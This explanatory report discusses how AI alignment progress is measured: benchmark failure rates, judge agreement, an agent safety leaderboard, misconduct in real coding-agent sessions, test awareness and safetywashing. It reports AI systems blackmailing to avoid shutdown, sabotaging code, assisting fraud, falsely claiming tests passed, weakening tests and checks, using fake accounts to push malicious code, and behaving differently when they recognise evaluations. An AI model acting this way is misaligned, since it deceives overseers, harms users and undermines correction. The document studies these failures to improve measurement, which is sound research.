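Absolute measures, such as how often a model misbehaves or passes a test, don't change when a competitor is added. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. Most scenarios put the model under some pressure. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a well-known start-up programme, and the model passes if it sticks to its criticism. In many others, the pressure escalates only if the model shows signs of giving way. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a pass.

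All the models faced the same scenarios and the same judge, so the results allow a direct comparison of generations:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.1% to 10.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | 36.0% to 12.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 37.6% to 29.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 38.9% to 36.2% |
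| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Maverick | 45.1% to 42.6% |

The last two improvements could be chance, but the first three are too large for that, and they support Arena's statement with a different method. A ranking would show that Anthropic's newer model came first, but not that it still failed in one scenario out of ten, half as often as its predecessor. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so this doesn't imply a 10% failure rate in ordinary use.

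To check the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people grade each of 50 conversations. The average human score correlated with the judge's at 0.84. When they sorted the scores into passes, borderline cases and failures, the people and the judge agreed on 70% of conversations. They had deliberately included many borderline cases, so agreement across all the scenarios is probably higher. However, the people and the judge often gave different reasons and rarely agreed on which faults a conversation contained, so the overall pass rates are more trustworthy than the details of what went wrong. The judge was one of the models under test, although Petrova and Burden found negligible bias towards other Claude models.

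A fixed test can become less useful as models improve. Petrova and Burden found that models already scored near the maximum on some behaviours, such as refusing to produce harmful content, and they plan to add scenarios where models remain weak. That will make the test more useful but lower its pass rates. If a model passes 90% of the original 904 scenarios and 60% of 100 new ones, its overall rate falls to 87% even though its behaviour has not changed. Reporting results for the original scenarios separately would keep them comparable with earlier results.

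New kinds of misconduct may also appear outside the test. In 2025, researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Finding new failures doesn't show that alignment has become worse, because researchers keep looking in new places and the agents can do more. But improvement on the blackmail scenarios alone wouldn't show that a model behaves better in general.

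Arena has also begun to test agents on a fixed set of requests. 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the agent safety leaderboard that Arena published on 3 December. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Each of fifteen models with published weights received every request five times in an isolated environment, and other models judged whether it had actually helped.

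On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. If ties counted as half a win, the ratings of the first two would differ by only about 17 points, although Kimi complied more than twice as often as Inkling.

The compliance rate depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per request. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of the requests. If its runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 95%, so it must consistently refuse some requests and accept others. A developer worried about persistent attackers would need the rate of complying at least once. Comparisons across years would need to use the same number of attempts per request.

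According to 凤凰网, in 29.5% of cases a model that eventually refused had already taken some action. If a later version of the test counted these cases as failures rather than refusals, failure rates could be much higher for the same behaviour.

The leaderboard measures only compliance with dangerous requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Anthropic's instructions about evasive answers addressed the same problem in 2022. The Safety Index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with one that uses adversarial techniques to try to overcome refusals. Such an index could rise because models give fewer harmful answers or because they refuse fewer harmless requests, so a claim about progress needs the separate results as well as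 the total.

### Misconduct in real use

Fixed scenarios can't show how often misconduct happens in practice. A study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions looked for overselling, such as reporting that tests had passed when the agent had never run them. It also looked for evasion of monitoring, which meant weakening tests, reviews or other checks without permission. An AI judge applied written definitions, and a second model then argued against every verdict of severe misconduct. In the public part of the data, about 2% of sessions contained severe overselling and about 2% severe evasion of monitoring.

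At such low rates, false alarms can distort the measured change. Suppose misconduct falls from 1% of sessions to 0.5%, but the judge also wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. The measured rate then falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, so a halving looks like a drop of only a quarter. Switching to a judge that raises fewer false alarms could lower the measured rate by more than the real improvement did. The second check reduces false alarms among severe cases. Anyone can apply the written definitions to later sessions, preferably with the same judge.

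The figures can't be used to rank the models, because each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data. A trend over time would have a similar problem, since people give stronger agents harder and longer tasks. Agent Arena sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls during one week, and several thousand were far longer.

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step and a typical task takes 20 steps. About 2.0% of tasks will involve misconduct. If its successor is half as likely to misbehave at each step but users give it tasks with 60 steps, that share rises to 3.0%. The successor behaves better per step, which is what developers care about when they compare training methods, but users encounter misconduct in more of their tasks, and an unauthorised action may do more damage in a larger task.

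Reporting rates for tasks of similar length and type would separate the two effects. Random assignment also helps, but only among models available at the same time. To compare 2026 with 2028, an operator would have to keep giving some of the new tasks to a frozen agent from 2026, or run the new agents on saved tasks from that year. However, an old agent may fail at newer tasks before it has a chance to misbehave, so its low misconduct rate could reflect a lack of ability.

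### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a safety test may behave differently than it would in real use. If newer models recognise tests more often and then behave better, their scores can improve faster than their behaviour in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that it was the most aggressive model in the tests, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation.

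Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. The tests presented agents with warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for those that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

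An experiment supported this explanation. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially. Telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might bypass a restriction it would otherwise follow.

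These results weaken the assumption that recognising a test always makes a model look safer, but they don't make test scores comparable over time. Suppose an old model handles 80% of test situations and 90% of real ones correctly, and a new model handles 88% and 91%. The tests show a gain of eight percentage points, but real behaviour has improved by only one. The other seven points come from the new model's better understanding of what the test is about.

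Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly, which would let readers correct for it. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that search for failures. An improvement that appears both in fixed tests and in monitoring of real use is more convincing than either alone, because a model that recognises tests would distort only the test results, while harder tasks in real use would affect only the monitoring.

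### Whether alignment scores track capability

Even an accurate test can measure something other than alignment. A more capable model gives fewer false answers and understands instructions better, so it may score higher on a safety test even if its developer has made no progress in alignment. Petrova and Burden cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Ren and colleagues called presenting such capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". One of their examples was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat falsehoods.

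Scores on some alignment tests don't rise with general capability. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for power-seeking and unethical behaviour in text-based games, correlated negatively with capability. Honesty did not correlate with general capability in MASK, another benchmark that Petrova and Burden cite. Their own results don't follow capability closely either. GPT-5 Mini passed 79.2% of the scenarios, ahead of the larger Gemini 3.0 Pro at 70.9%. Mistral Large 3 came last with 42.8%, behind the smaller Mistral Small 3.2.

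Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others, which they interpret as a general alignment factor. We would expect this pattern if some developers trained their models more carefully in every respect. But researchers have found a similar general factor in capability tests, and capability could produce the same pattern if it influenced all the alignment scores. We therefore can't tell from this factor whether alignment has improved separately from capability.

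A more direct check is to estimate how much of an improvement could be predicted from capability. Suppose that, among models released in the same year, those with 100 more points on a capability scale pass 5 percentage points more of an alignment test. A new model has 150 more points than its predecessor and passes 10 percentage points more of the test. Capability would account for 7.5 of those percentage points, and the other 2.5 might come from better alignment training. The estimate is rough because the leading companies may invest more in both capability and alignment, so some of the improvement attributed to capability may come from alignment work.

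Whether to make this correction depends on the question. A developer that wants to know whether its alignment training works needs the corrected figure. For someone deciding whether to let an agent manage their files, a lower rate of unauthorised deletions is an improvement even if it came entirely from greater competence. That person should be more cautious about an improvement on a test like TruthfulQA, because a model that knows more facts can still lie when lying would help it finish a task.
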